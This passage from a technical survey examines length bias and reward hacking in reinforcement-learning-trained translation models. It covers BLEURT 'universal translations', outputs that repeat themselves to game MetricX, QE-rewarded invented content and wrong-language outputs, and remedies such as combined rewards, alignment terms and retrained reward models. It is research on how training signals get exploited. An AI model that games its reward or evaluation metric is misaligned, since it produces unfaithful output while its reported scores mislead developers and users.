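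fits those labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise R, with a KL penalty to limit drift. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to score length.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that this effect was large. They trained versions of LLaMA on three sets of preferences and compared the rewards of answers of similar length to see how much of the improvement came from something other than length.

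| Preference data | Tokens per answer before | Tokens per answer after | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 27% |

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

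On general questions, a panel of judges simulated by language models preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favored long answers, but the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on general questions, so length alone was not enough to make them prefer an answer.

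Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit answer length, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty on length. These often made answers shorter than standard RLHF did, but never as short as they were before RLHF. Balancing the preference data by length removed the reward model's length bias on general questions, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

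None of these experiments involved translation, so applying their results to it is an inference. The source largely fixes the length of a faithful translation, so a model trained to give fuller answers could most easily lengthen its output by adding a note or a second version. The WMT outputs support this explanation only weakly. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, yet the model hardly commented. A general bias towards length should also affect long, clear segments, but the comments clustered on short, ambiguous ones. Raters who reward a model for clearing up ambiguous requests would produce that pattern, though this is also untested here.

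### Asking for the translation only

Whatever the cause, a plain instruction removes much of the extra text. In *Prompting LLMs*, a study of length control, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) had eight open models translate English into three languages with five examples in the prompt. They then added "output translation only" to the prompt and counted how many outputs contained a newline, which usually marked the start of an explanation. The table shows the results for German.

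| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 16% | 3% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen 2 (7B) | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper, the models were not fine-tuned on instructions. That may be wrong, because the printed outputs include phrases typical of a chat assistant, such as "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation". If they were chat models, the result is weak evidence of whether a purely pretrained model such as BLOOM would follow instructions.

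Counting newlines also misses anything added on the same line as the translation. In later experiments, Javorský and colleagues used both the instruction and a cut at the first newline, but Mixtral's German outputs were still about 1.4 times as long as their sources, compared with about 1.15 times for the references.

Briakou and colleagues likewise report that asking for only the translation works quite well, though they give no figures and don't expect it to prevent every refusal. The problem still occurs in commercial work. Vasileva and Sim saw enough chatty openings during development that they built a test set of 695 artificial ones, such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:". They consider such openings a minor fault.

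### When the extra text is useful

These methods sometimes delete text that would help the reader. In one of Javorský and colleagues' examples, Qwen 2 translated "Not surprisingly" as "Überraschenderweise", which means "surprisingly". After a line break, it offered a "more accurate" version that restored the negation. Cutting the output at the newline leaves only the mistranslation. In another example, Llama 3 wrote an introductory sentence and put the Spanish translation two lines further down, so the same cut would leave only the introduction.

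Notes can also reveal changes that a reader would otherwise miss. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated a remark about a $699 budget model into German, it replaced the dollar sign with a euro sign and added a note that it had done so because euros are more common in German-speaking countries. The change is an error, since 699 euros is a different price. An instruction to output only the translation might have removed the note without preventing the change.

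If the source is ambiguous, two labelled alternatives can be more faithful than one confident guess. For example, "More miniature stuff" doesn't show how informal the German should be, so someone using a chat assistant may welcome the choice. The same output would be useless in a subtitle file. Briakou and colleagues object that models get no credit for such help if all commentary is suppressed, and suggest evaluating translations in context.

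Explanations inside the translation itself are harder to defend. When translating a story into Chinese, Command R+ inserted a translator's note saying that Cerberus is the dog that guards the underworld in Greek mythology. A human translator might put that in a footnote, which the reader could ignore. Clarifications that aren't marked as notes are riskier still, and correct ones may be rare. Of 59 segments that Vasileva and Sim's alignment check had flagged but human annotators had not marked as over-generation, only 3 were strictly cases of explicitation. Many of the others were alignment mistakes or ordinary differences in wording.

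Briakou and colleagues also suggest structured output, which puts the translation in one field and any alternatives or comments in another. This avoids part of this conflict, because a subtitling program could read only the translation while a person checking the price could still see the note about the euro sign.

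## Rewards that compare the output with a reference translation

Reinforcement learning can directly penalise a missing or invented clause because it scores the model's own translations, which cross-entropy never does. The model generates several complete translations, a scoring function gives each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The simplest reward is similarity to the reference.

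### Scoring whole outputs

Training of this kind maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward of the model's outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y, reference)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. Minimum risk training, which Wang and Sennrich used against hallucinations on unfamiliar text, is the same idea except that it minimises an expected loss instead of maximising an expected reward. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for neural translation networks and illustrated it with a source that has only three possible translations. The table gives the paper's numbers for two of its imaginary models, with losses rewritten as rewards.

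| Translation | Reward | Probability, poor model | Probability, good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Real sources have far too many possible translations to list, so training works with a sample:

1. The model writes a number of translations of the same source.
2. The scoring function compares each one with the reference.
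3. Training raises the probability of translations that score above the sample's average and lowers the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference.

This is the policy-gradient method. For the poor model in the table, the average reward is 0.50, so an update would raise the probability of the first translation, lower that of the second and leave that of the third unchanged. The update uses only the value of each reward, so any scoring function will work, including one without a useful gradient, such as a word count.

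The end token matters much more with these rewards than under cross-entropy, where it is one prediction among many. A translation that stops halfway through the source gets one low score, and the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the early end token.

Shen and colleagues started from a network already trained with cross-entropy. They sampled 100 translations per source sentence and added the reference to the sample. They then weighted each translation by its probability raised to the power of 0.005. Two translations whose probabilities differ by a factor of 22,000 get weights that differ by about 5%, so the objective is close to a plain average over the sample. BLEU fell sharply with a power of 0.1.

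With BLEU as the reward, minimum risk training raised BLEU on the test sets by up to 7.2 points for Chinese to English, by 1.4 for English to French and by 1.6 for English to German. Higher BLEU is weak evidence by itself, since the training maximises it, but two evaluators who compared 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations also preferred the new ones (54% and 53% of the time, against 22% and 25% for the old ones). In one example, the original network translated a mention of two Senate foreign policy assistants as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant". After minimum risk training, the translation included both assistants and the Senate.

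### How BLEU acts on length

BLEU multiplies a penalty for short output by an average of four precisions:

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. The precision p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to sequences of four. Extra words lower the precisions because they match nothing, but missing words do not, so BLEU needs the first factor, the brevity penalty.

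Take the ten-word reference "From the balcony guests enjoy a view of the sea" and suppose it renders its source exactly. The table ignores punctuation. (Training uses a slightly smoothed version of BLEU for single sentences, so the actual rewards would differ a little.)

| Output | Change | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | none | 1.00 |
| "... enjoy a breathtaking view of the sea" | one-word addition | 0.70 |
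| "... guests have a view of the sea" | correct paraphrase | 0.66 |
| "From the balcony guests enjoy a view" | omission of three words | 0.65 |
| "... of the sea and can watch passing ships" | addition of five words | 0.63 |

BLEU therefore discourages translations that are too short or too long. But it scores the correct paraphrase about the same as the omission, and lower than the translation that adds "breathtaking". Changing one word in the middle of a sentence can stop as many as four of its four-word sequences from matching the reference, whether or not the meaning has changed.

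Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the recent work described below uses, can magnify such small differences. It subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a model sampled only the four altered sentences, "breathtaking" would score just 0.04 above the average, but that is 1.6 standard deviations. Training would strongly reinforce the addition and barely change the paraphrase's probability.

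The effect on average length is easier to measure. In *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Neubig (2016) trained seven Japanese-English networks on scientific papers, first with cross-entropy and then with BLEU as the reward. He also tried the older remedy of adding a fixed bonus per word during beam search. The table shows his results, averaged over the seven networks.

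| Method | Output length, compared with references | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90% | 23.5 |
| Cross-entropy with a bonus per word | 100% | 25.2 |
| Minimum risk training, no bonus | 98% | 26.1 |

So the networks learned from the reward to write translations of about the right length without help from the search. Much of the gain in BLEU seems to have come from length, because the bonus alone produced nearly two thirds of that gain.

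A reward can act only on what the model produces during training. Shen and colleagues' training data contained no sentence above 50 words, and their network still wrote translations that were much too short for very long sources. The choice of overlap measure also matters. When they trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, BLEU fell slightly and NIST, a relative of BLEU, fell from 8.26 to 6.02. Under TER, a missing word counts as one edit, the same as a wrong word, so a model can skip words it is likely to get wrong without worsening its score. Shorter output would explain the drop, though this is only a guess.

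### Additions in the reference

Like cross-entropy, a BLEU reward doesn't compare the output with the source. If the source says only that the bridge remains closed, but the reference reads "The bridge remains closed, police said", the model gets the full reward only by adding "police said" as well.

The two objectives differ in how common the invention must be. Under cross-entropy, the imaginary model that expected "police said" had the lower loss once slightly more than 5% of the references contained the clause. Under BLEU (again ignoring punctuation), these are the scores:

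| | Reference with "police said" | Reference without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output with "police said" | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Output without it | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Adding the clause raises the expected reward only if more than about 56% of the references contain it. Below that share, the best policy never adds it, because the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the output with the best average score. A model trained with cross-entropy would still add the clause in some of its samples, but training with a reward should remove these additions even from sampled output. Above the threshold, training with a reward makes the model add the clause every time instead of just often.

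This calculation assumes a perfectly trained model. It fits the general picture that minimum risk training helps with fidelity, but none of the experiments here counted additions of this kind.

### Universal translations

BLEU penalizes valid paraphrases, which is a good reason to look for a reward that measures meaning. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT scores the output against the reference, and COMET also uses the source. Both agree with human judgement better than BLEU does on ordinary translations. Using them as rewards is a harder test, because training pushes the model toward any output that scores well, even one unlike an ordinary translation.

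In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this test with six metrics and six translation directions, using minimum risk training. When they trained an English-German network on BLEURT, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. Instead of translating, the network produced the same clumsy German praise of a hotel's location and helpful staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed in one capital letter for another 386.

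Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because BLEURT scores it highly against any reference. It scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." They trace it to the many hotel reviews in the English-German training data, which made such sentences easy for the network to produce. BLEURT's own training data comes partly from similar text, which may have led the metric to score such sentences too highly.

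BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other, failed in a different way. Training on it produced "Mallorca!" over and over. One variant measures only how probable the reference is given the output, and Yan and colleagues found universal suffixes that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score on this variant. This happens because the variant measures recall, as reconstruction does, and everything in the reference can still be recovered from the output when other text follows the translation.

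The collapse did not occur with every metric or language direction. BLEURT worked as a reward for translation into English, and COMET never produced universal translations, although BLEU fell by 15% when COMET was the reward for English to German. Training on COMET reached its best score after 550 updates, while the collapsed BLEURT model reached its best after 5,750, so stopping early would have hidden the problem.

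These were translation-only networks, but learned rewards still fail with language models. *GRRM* (2026) reports severe failures in translation out of English with the reward model PQM-GenRM. The failures occurred whether or not the translation model reasoned before answering, and the paper attributes them to the reward model.

### Combining rewards

Yan and colleagues found two remedies. One mixes the reward with ordinary cross-entropy:

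L = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT no longer collapsed. A model that favours a hotel review gives most references a very low probability, so the cross-entropy term penalizes it heavily. The other remedy averages BLEURT with a second metric, since an output that exploits one metric will often score badly on the other. On the English-German test set, the BLEURT-trained network's outputs had been about as varied as 96 equally frequent sentences. With either BERTScore or COMET added, they were as varied as the human references. Yan and colleagues point out that averaging can't help if both metrics share a flaw, and their method wouldn't reveal such a flaw either.

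*Beyond BLEU* (2019) trained models on a reward that combined a learned measure of semantic similarity with a length penalty. For all four languages tested, this raised BLEU more than training on BLEU itself did. *PEGRL* (2026) handles the crudest failures with a fixed reward of −1 for any output that repeats excessively or does not end.

Work on language models has mostly settled on adding BLEU to a learned score. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the reward options by training Qwen2.5, a general language model, with GRPO. Its learned reward was COMETKiwi, a quality estimation score. It used XCOMET, which also takes the reference as input, only for evaluation. The table shows English-to-Chinese results for the seven-billion-parameter model.

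| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both, added together | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on COMETKiwi alone lowered BLEU by eight points. Training on BLEU alone barely changed the learned scores here, and from Chinese to English it pushed both below their starting values. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a milder version of the same mismatch, which it calls reward overfitting. In its experiments, rewarding BLEU didn't give the largest gain in COMET.

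Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, saw the same fall in BLEU when they rewarded only COMET or COMETKiwi. They regard it as reward hacking, saying the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied source words to raise its score. When they rewarded BLEU along with COMET, both scores rose. Feng and colleagues interpret their own, very similar result more positively, as a freer style that keeps the meaning but departs from the reference's wording.

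The scores can't settle this disagreement. Substituting one synonym lowered the balcony sentence's score from 1.00 to 0.66, so a model that learned to paraphrase well would lose a lot of BLEU without adding or dropping anything. The rise in XCOMET supports Feng and colleagues' view, but only weakly, because XCOMET is closely related to COMETKiwi. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tend to agree, and such metrics could well share a weakness. Copied source words, however, are plainly errors, and counting them along with additions and omissions would show how much of the lost BLEU they explain.

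Adding BLEU is a sensible precaution in either case because it penalizes output that drifts far from the reference. But it also discourages good free translations and rewards any addition that the reference contains.

### The KL penalty

The other common safeguard is the KL penalty, which limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. It changes the objective to

expected reward − β × KL(P, P₀)

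where P₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows when the trained model favours outputs that the starting model considered improbable. For a given source, the best possible model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

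P₀(y | x) × exp(R(y) / β)

Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, the starting model opens 30% of its translations with a remark such as "Sure! Here is the translation", which lowers the reward by 0.1. In the second, a universal translation starts with a probability of one in a billion, but its reward is 0.2 higher than that of a proper translation. The table gives the probabilities of the remark and the universal translation after ideal training.

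| β | Translation with a chatty opening | Universal translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | about 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 14% | 7 in a billion |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | less than 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 33% |

A strong penalty keeps out the universal translation because the starting model would almost never have written it, but the penalty also preserves the chatty opening, which the starting model wrote often. In this example, a β of 0.03 handles both reasonably well, but other cases may have no such value. If the reward is the same with or without the opening, the opening's probability stays at 30% whatever β is.

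That can easily happen when a reward covers only part of the output. Feng and colleagues' model writes its reasoning in one marked field and its translation in another, and the metric scores only the translation. Remarks in the reasoning field therefore do not affect the reward. They are harmless because a program can discard the field. A small addition inside the translation that the metric overlooks would do more harm. The penalty would keep such additions at whatever rate the model had learned from its references.

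A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent new additions either. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of the smaller model they wanted to improve, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. They then trained the smaller model to increase this reward, with a KL penalty in the objective. The reward kept rising and the translations stayed a normal length, but the model began adding content that was not in the source. To address this, they repeatedly retrained the reward model on the smaller model's latest outputs and also trained it to predict BLEU. They used predicted BLEU instead of the real score because references can contain errors.

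Developers of translation models now use the penalty lightly or not at all. Feng and colleagues set β to zero in their main experiments after finding that the penalty limited response length without improving translation quality. The responses are mostly reasoning, so this finding is weak evidence about the length of translations. Ye and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.05, and the average of their three quality scores stayed between 64.4 and 64.9. Neither comparison counted additions or omissions, so the penalty's effect on fidelity is still unmeasured.

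## Rewards computed from the source, and how models exploit them

A quality estimation (QE) reward is the closest thing in current use to a penalty for diverging from the source. Training again maximises an expected reward, but the source takes the place of the reference:

J = Σ P(y | x) × QE(x, y)

If the source mentions only that the bridge remains closed, a perfect QE metric would give a lower score to any translation that adds "police said", even if the reference contains the clause. QE rewards also require only source-language text for training, so they are attractive for languages with few translated texts.

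Real QE scores are learned, like those of BLEURT and COMET, so training on them can likewise reinforce outputs that score highly by mistake.

### Five invented rules about whisky

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, gave an early account of this failure. They trained Llama 2 and NLLB-200, a translation-only network that covers 200 languages, with a simple method called RAFT:

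1. The model writes eight translations of a source sentence.
2. A QE model scores each of them.
3. The translation model trains on the highest-scoring one, as if it were a reference.

One of their Chinese sources is a headline about how to drink Red Label whisky. The table shows the QE scores of three outputs when the requested output language was English.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
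| The same, followed by five invented rules, such as never drinking alone | 5.60 |
| A German translation | 4.58 |

The correct translation has the lowest score. One possible explanation is that it ends in a colon, so a list is a natural continuation, and a QE model that gives too much weight to fluent, complete text might score the longer version higher.

RAFT can spread such an error quickly because it trains the model on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs share a flaw that always earns the highest reward. If RAFT picks the best of eight outputs for each source, 7.7% of the new training translations will have the flaw. If the model then produces the flaw at that rate, the next round raises it to 47% and the one after that to 99%. Real training moves more slowly, but He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language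 were uncommon in the early and middle stages and could then surge.

With one QE model as the reward, translation quality fell while the reward rose in three of the four combinations of model and language group. The worst case was NLLB-200 on language pairs with little training data. The table gives its test scores before training, after RAFT, and after a corrected version, RAFT+.

| Direction | COMET: before | RAFT | RAFT+ | BLEURT: before | RAFT | RAFT+ |
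|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

RAFT raised the average COMET score by 2.4 points and lowered BLEURT by 18. When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. For Czech to Ukrainian, the COMET score was even slightly higher for the damaged model than for the corrected one, although COMET compares each output with a reference. The researchers suspect that COMET shares a weakness with the QE model, which comes from the same family of metrics.

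### A penalty for wrong length and wrong language

RAFT+ changes the reward in one way:

reward = QE(x, y) − P, if the output is in the wrong language or its length ratio lies outside a set range

reward = QE(x, y), otherwise

The researchers made the penalty P infinite, so a faulty output can never score higher than an acceptable one. With the penalty, BLEURT scores rose steadily in all four combinations. In one of them, the quality estimation (QE) reward fell during training while BLEURT improved.

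Professional translators also compared Llama 2's translations from before and after RAFT+. They judged the later translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. These figures include ties, so they mainly show that the training rarely made a translation worse.

With RAFT+, about 10,000 untranslated sentences improved Llama 2 more than further training on up to three million sentence pairs from WikiMatrix, the mined corpus in which Briakou and Carpuat's annotators had found many small differences in meaning. The model's own best translations may have been cleaner training data than the mined references.

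The penalty can't catch an addition if the translation is of normal length and in the right language. Any upper limit on relative length that excluded the Dutch sentence that wrongly names North Korea would also exclude the correct Italian translation of "NSW government architect", which is much longer relative to its source. He et al. acknowledge that hallucinations remain undetected and might still distort training. They add that automatic language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text.

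### Adding word alignment to the reward

Two years later, in *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reported the same failures with a stronger QE model, MetricX-24. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, and follow the MQM scale (1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one). One of their examples is an English sentence, to be translated into Chinese, about two American sports bodies that share the aim of making gymnastics safe for athletes.

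| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A Chinese translation, a label, and the same translation again | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |

The output with the best score of the four contains an invented clause about athletes being able to concentrate on training and competing without worrying about safety. XCOMET scored that output 81 out of 100 and the Korean one 98, so the two metrics miss different errors.

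Repeating the translation exploits MetricX because the same network can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives all the texts joined together. When an output contains the translation twice, the second copy can pass for a reference that the first matches perfectly. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in every output. Larger models didn't, but this case shows that a reward can create over-generation that was not in the training data.

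Liu and colleagues call their remedy WALAR. It adds two checks to the QE score:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1, otherwise

F1 measures word alignment. An embedding model turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. An aligner then compares every source word with every word of the translation and links the pairs that are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of links divided by the length of the translation, and recall is the number of links divided by the length of the source. F1 is their harmonic mean. Unlike coverage and reconstruction, this reward can fall when the translation contains words that match nothing in the source.

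The language check has to come first because a score that ignores language would not penalise a copy of the source, which aligns perfectly with the source and adds or omits nothing. To stop models from mixing in source words, WALAR also masks passages that are not in the target language before it computes the alignment.

The researchers trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, on untranslated sentences only, using GRPO with a light KL penalty. They also trained versions without some of the checks. The quality scores in the table are averages for translation out of a set of representative languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on parts of words, and any output in the wrong language gets an XCOMET score of zero.

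| Training reward | Wrong language | Mean tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| QE | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| QE and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| QE, language check and alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62.0 | | |

The starting model's outputs were 34% longer than the references. Training with the QE reward and a language check, but no alignment term, reduced the excess only to 27%, while adding the alignment term brought the average length to within about 5% of the references. Liu and colleagues describe the model trained without the alignment term as prone to over-translation, but these figures aren't evidence that the QE reward caused the excess, because the starting model's outputs were even longer.

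The drop to 40 tokens under QE alone isn't good evidence of omissions either. Nearly all of those outputs were in the wrong language, so their length isn't comparable with the references' length. The paper reports that QE training can leave a model just repeating the source.

The alignment term slightly lowered XCOMET even as it raised spBLEU by almost six points. A separate test on validation data, with different weights for the alignment term, shows the same conflict:

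| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | −4.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | −4.8 | 74.0 |
| 20 | 19.7 | −5.3 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | −5.4 | 71.1 |

A weight of 5 gives about four fifths of the gain in spBLEU. Training on a learned metric can inflate learned scores, so Liu and colleagues trust spBLEU more here and chose a weight of 20. That is reasonable, but a stronger alignment term could also make translations more literal, and lower learned scores might correctly reflect that.

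For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human judges preferred the WALAR model to the starting model in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%. The judges did not compare the WALAR model with the version without the alignment term, so their ratings don't show which reading is right.

### What two invented words cost

Because precision and recall have the same numerator, F1 reduces to

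F1 = 2 × links / (source words + translation words)

In this example, the source and the translation have 20 words each, with 18 links between them. The table shows how several changes to the translation would affect the alignment part of the reward, F1 × 20.

| Change to the translation | Words | Links | Alignment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 18.00 |
| Add two words that match nothing | 22 | 18 | 17.14 |
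| Drop two words that each had a link | 18 | 16 | 16.84 |
| Drop two words that had no link | 18 | 18 | 18.95 |
| Add two words that each gain a link | 22 | 20 | 19.05 |

The formula deducts 0.86 points for two invented words, slightly less than the MQM scale deducts for a minor error. It only counts words, so the deduction is the same for "large and" as for "North Korea's". MetricX may deduct more if it detects the error. If MetricX scores the longer version at least 0.86 points higher, the addition does not lower the total reward. If it scores both versions the same, GRPO may still suppress the addition, because it magnifies small differences in reward.

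Dropping two unlinked words from the translation raises the reward by 0.95. Some unlinked words are additions, but others are articles or prepositions that the target language needs. A redundant synonym can even raise the reward, as the last row shows, because WALAR's definition lets one source word link to several words in the translation.

The formula also favours literal translation. For "He survived by the skin of his teeth", the word-for-word French version has nine words. If each of the eight English words has one link, the alignment reward is 18.8. The natural version, "Il a survécu de justesse", has five words, and its reward is 6.2 if only "He" and "survived" have a link. To offset the difference, MetricX would have to score the literal version 12.7 points lower, the equivalent of two and a half major errors. An aligner that links words more readily would narrow the gap, but it would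 also link more words that don't belong in the translation.

### Length bias in quality estimation

QE scores also depend on length itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this in two ways in *Penalizing Length* (2025, since revised). First, they took the opening five segments of documents that professionals had translated from English into ten languages and corrected. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to five. If the translations contain no errors, the score should stay the same.

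All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments in every language. On a scale of 0 to 100, MetricX-24 scored the passages 4.0 to 8.0 points lower, depending on the language, and CometKiwi scored them 1.5 to 5.6 points lower. Qwen3-8B, a language model prompted to mark errors, scored them 5.4 to 13.5 points lower. A minor error is worth 4 points on this scale.

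Some of the deductions may be justified, since professional translations also contain errors and a longer text can contain more of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large for such errors to explain. Their argument is more convincing for Qwen's drop of 13.5 points than for CometKiwi's drop of 1.5.

The bias matters most when a developer uses QE to choose training pairs from a large collection, because it favours short pairs. It matters less in RAFT and GRPO, which compare outputs for the same source, because a deduction that applies equally to all of them cancels out. An output that skips a sentence would still avoid part of the deduction. With MetricX, it would avoid 1 to 2 points per segment, which could decide the comparison only if the metric barely penalised the omission.

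The other experiment compares translations of the same source, which is closer to what happens in training. A language model rephrased existing translations, and the researchers kept 1,759 pairs of versions that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

| Metric | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Shorter version scored higher, into English |
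|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| XCOMET | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), prompted | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 (8B), prompted | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With this many pairs, chance could move a percentage by about three points, so several of these figures are compatible with no bias. The clearest cases of bias are MetricX out of English, CometKiwi into English, and Gemini, which favoured the longer version in both directions. CometKiwi's bias seems to grow with the difference in length. For Japanese to English, it scored the shorter version higher in 61% of pairs that differed by up to 20 tokens, and in all ten pairs that differed by more than 60.

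The whisky example is consistent with a general tendency to favour shorter text. The percentages are averages over equally good paraphrases, whereas RAFT selects the single output with the highest score, so it can choose a long output that was mistakenly scored 5.60.

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's deduction for long passages to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors, so the network apparently learned to associate length with errors. A larger network didn't reliably reduce the preference for shorter versions. But when they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied its output by the length, the deduction shrank for passages of more than three segments. Agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original on standard tests. They report this correction only for growing passages, so it may not remove the preference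 for shorter paraphrases.

### When the same metric trains and evaluates

A model trained on a metric should score well on it, so the score is poor evidence of quality. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics both to influence a system's outputs and to evaluate them. They studied the use of metrics to select training data and to choose among finished translations.

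One data selection experiment used small Gemma models trained on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of ten million. CometKiwi, MetricX and XCOMET each selected a training set, and each gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Most metrics still scored all three models higher than one trained on random pairs. So the selection probably helped, but the scores couldn't show which metric had selected the best data.

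Interference was stronger when decoding used a metric to choose the output directly. The translation model Tower generated 20 candidates per sentence, and minimum Bayes risk decoding picked the one most similar to the others according to a metric. The table shows English-to-Chinese results, with greedy search for comparison. Like BLEU, chrF measures overlap with the reference, but it compares characters.

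| Method | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Pombal and colleagues think a gain of more than one COMET point overstates how often people would prefer the new system here. A gain that size would normally mean that people prefer it more than 90% of the time. COMET and ChrF moved in the same direction for about 63% of individual sentences, and a minority of sentences where the two metrics disagreed distorted the averages. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less. The researchers also found the distortion when they compared COMET with human scores, so freer wording alone doesn't explain the loss of overlap with the reference.

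The usual precaution, evaluating with a different metric, therefore fails if the two metrics share a bias. In reinforcement learning, for example, COMET gave the damaged NLLB-200 model a higher score. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which uses systems that weren't tuned with any metric to learn how the interfering metric's score normally relates to the scores of many other metrics. It then predicts what the tuned system's score should have been. On a 2024 test set, MintAdjust ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It can't correct an error that all the other metrics share, such as an insertion that none of them penalises.

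### Retraining the reward model

A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as training changes the outputs it scores. This may explain the invented content in the RIVAL experiments on video subtitles, where Li and colleagues initially trained the reward model only on translations from before reinforcement learning. According to ratings by GPT-4o, the gap between the model's translations and the better ones narrowed and then widened, but the reward model's scores kept improving.

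Their remedy of retraining the reward model turns training into a contest. The reward model learns to increase the difference

average reward of GPT-4o's translations − average reward of the model's own translations

and the translation model then learns to reduce it. An invention that earned a high reward in one round can therefore become an example of a bad translation in the next.

The table shows the subtitle results for a version of RIVAL without its additional BLEU prediction. GPT-4o assigned the ratings, and the overall rating is the average of those for accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

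| Stage | Accuracy | Overall rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.0 |
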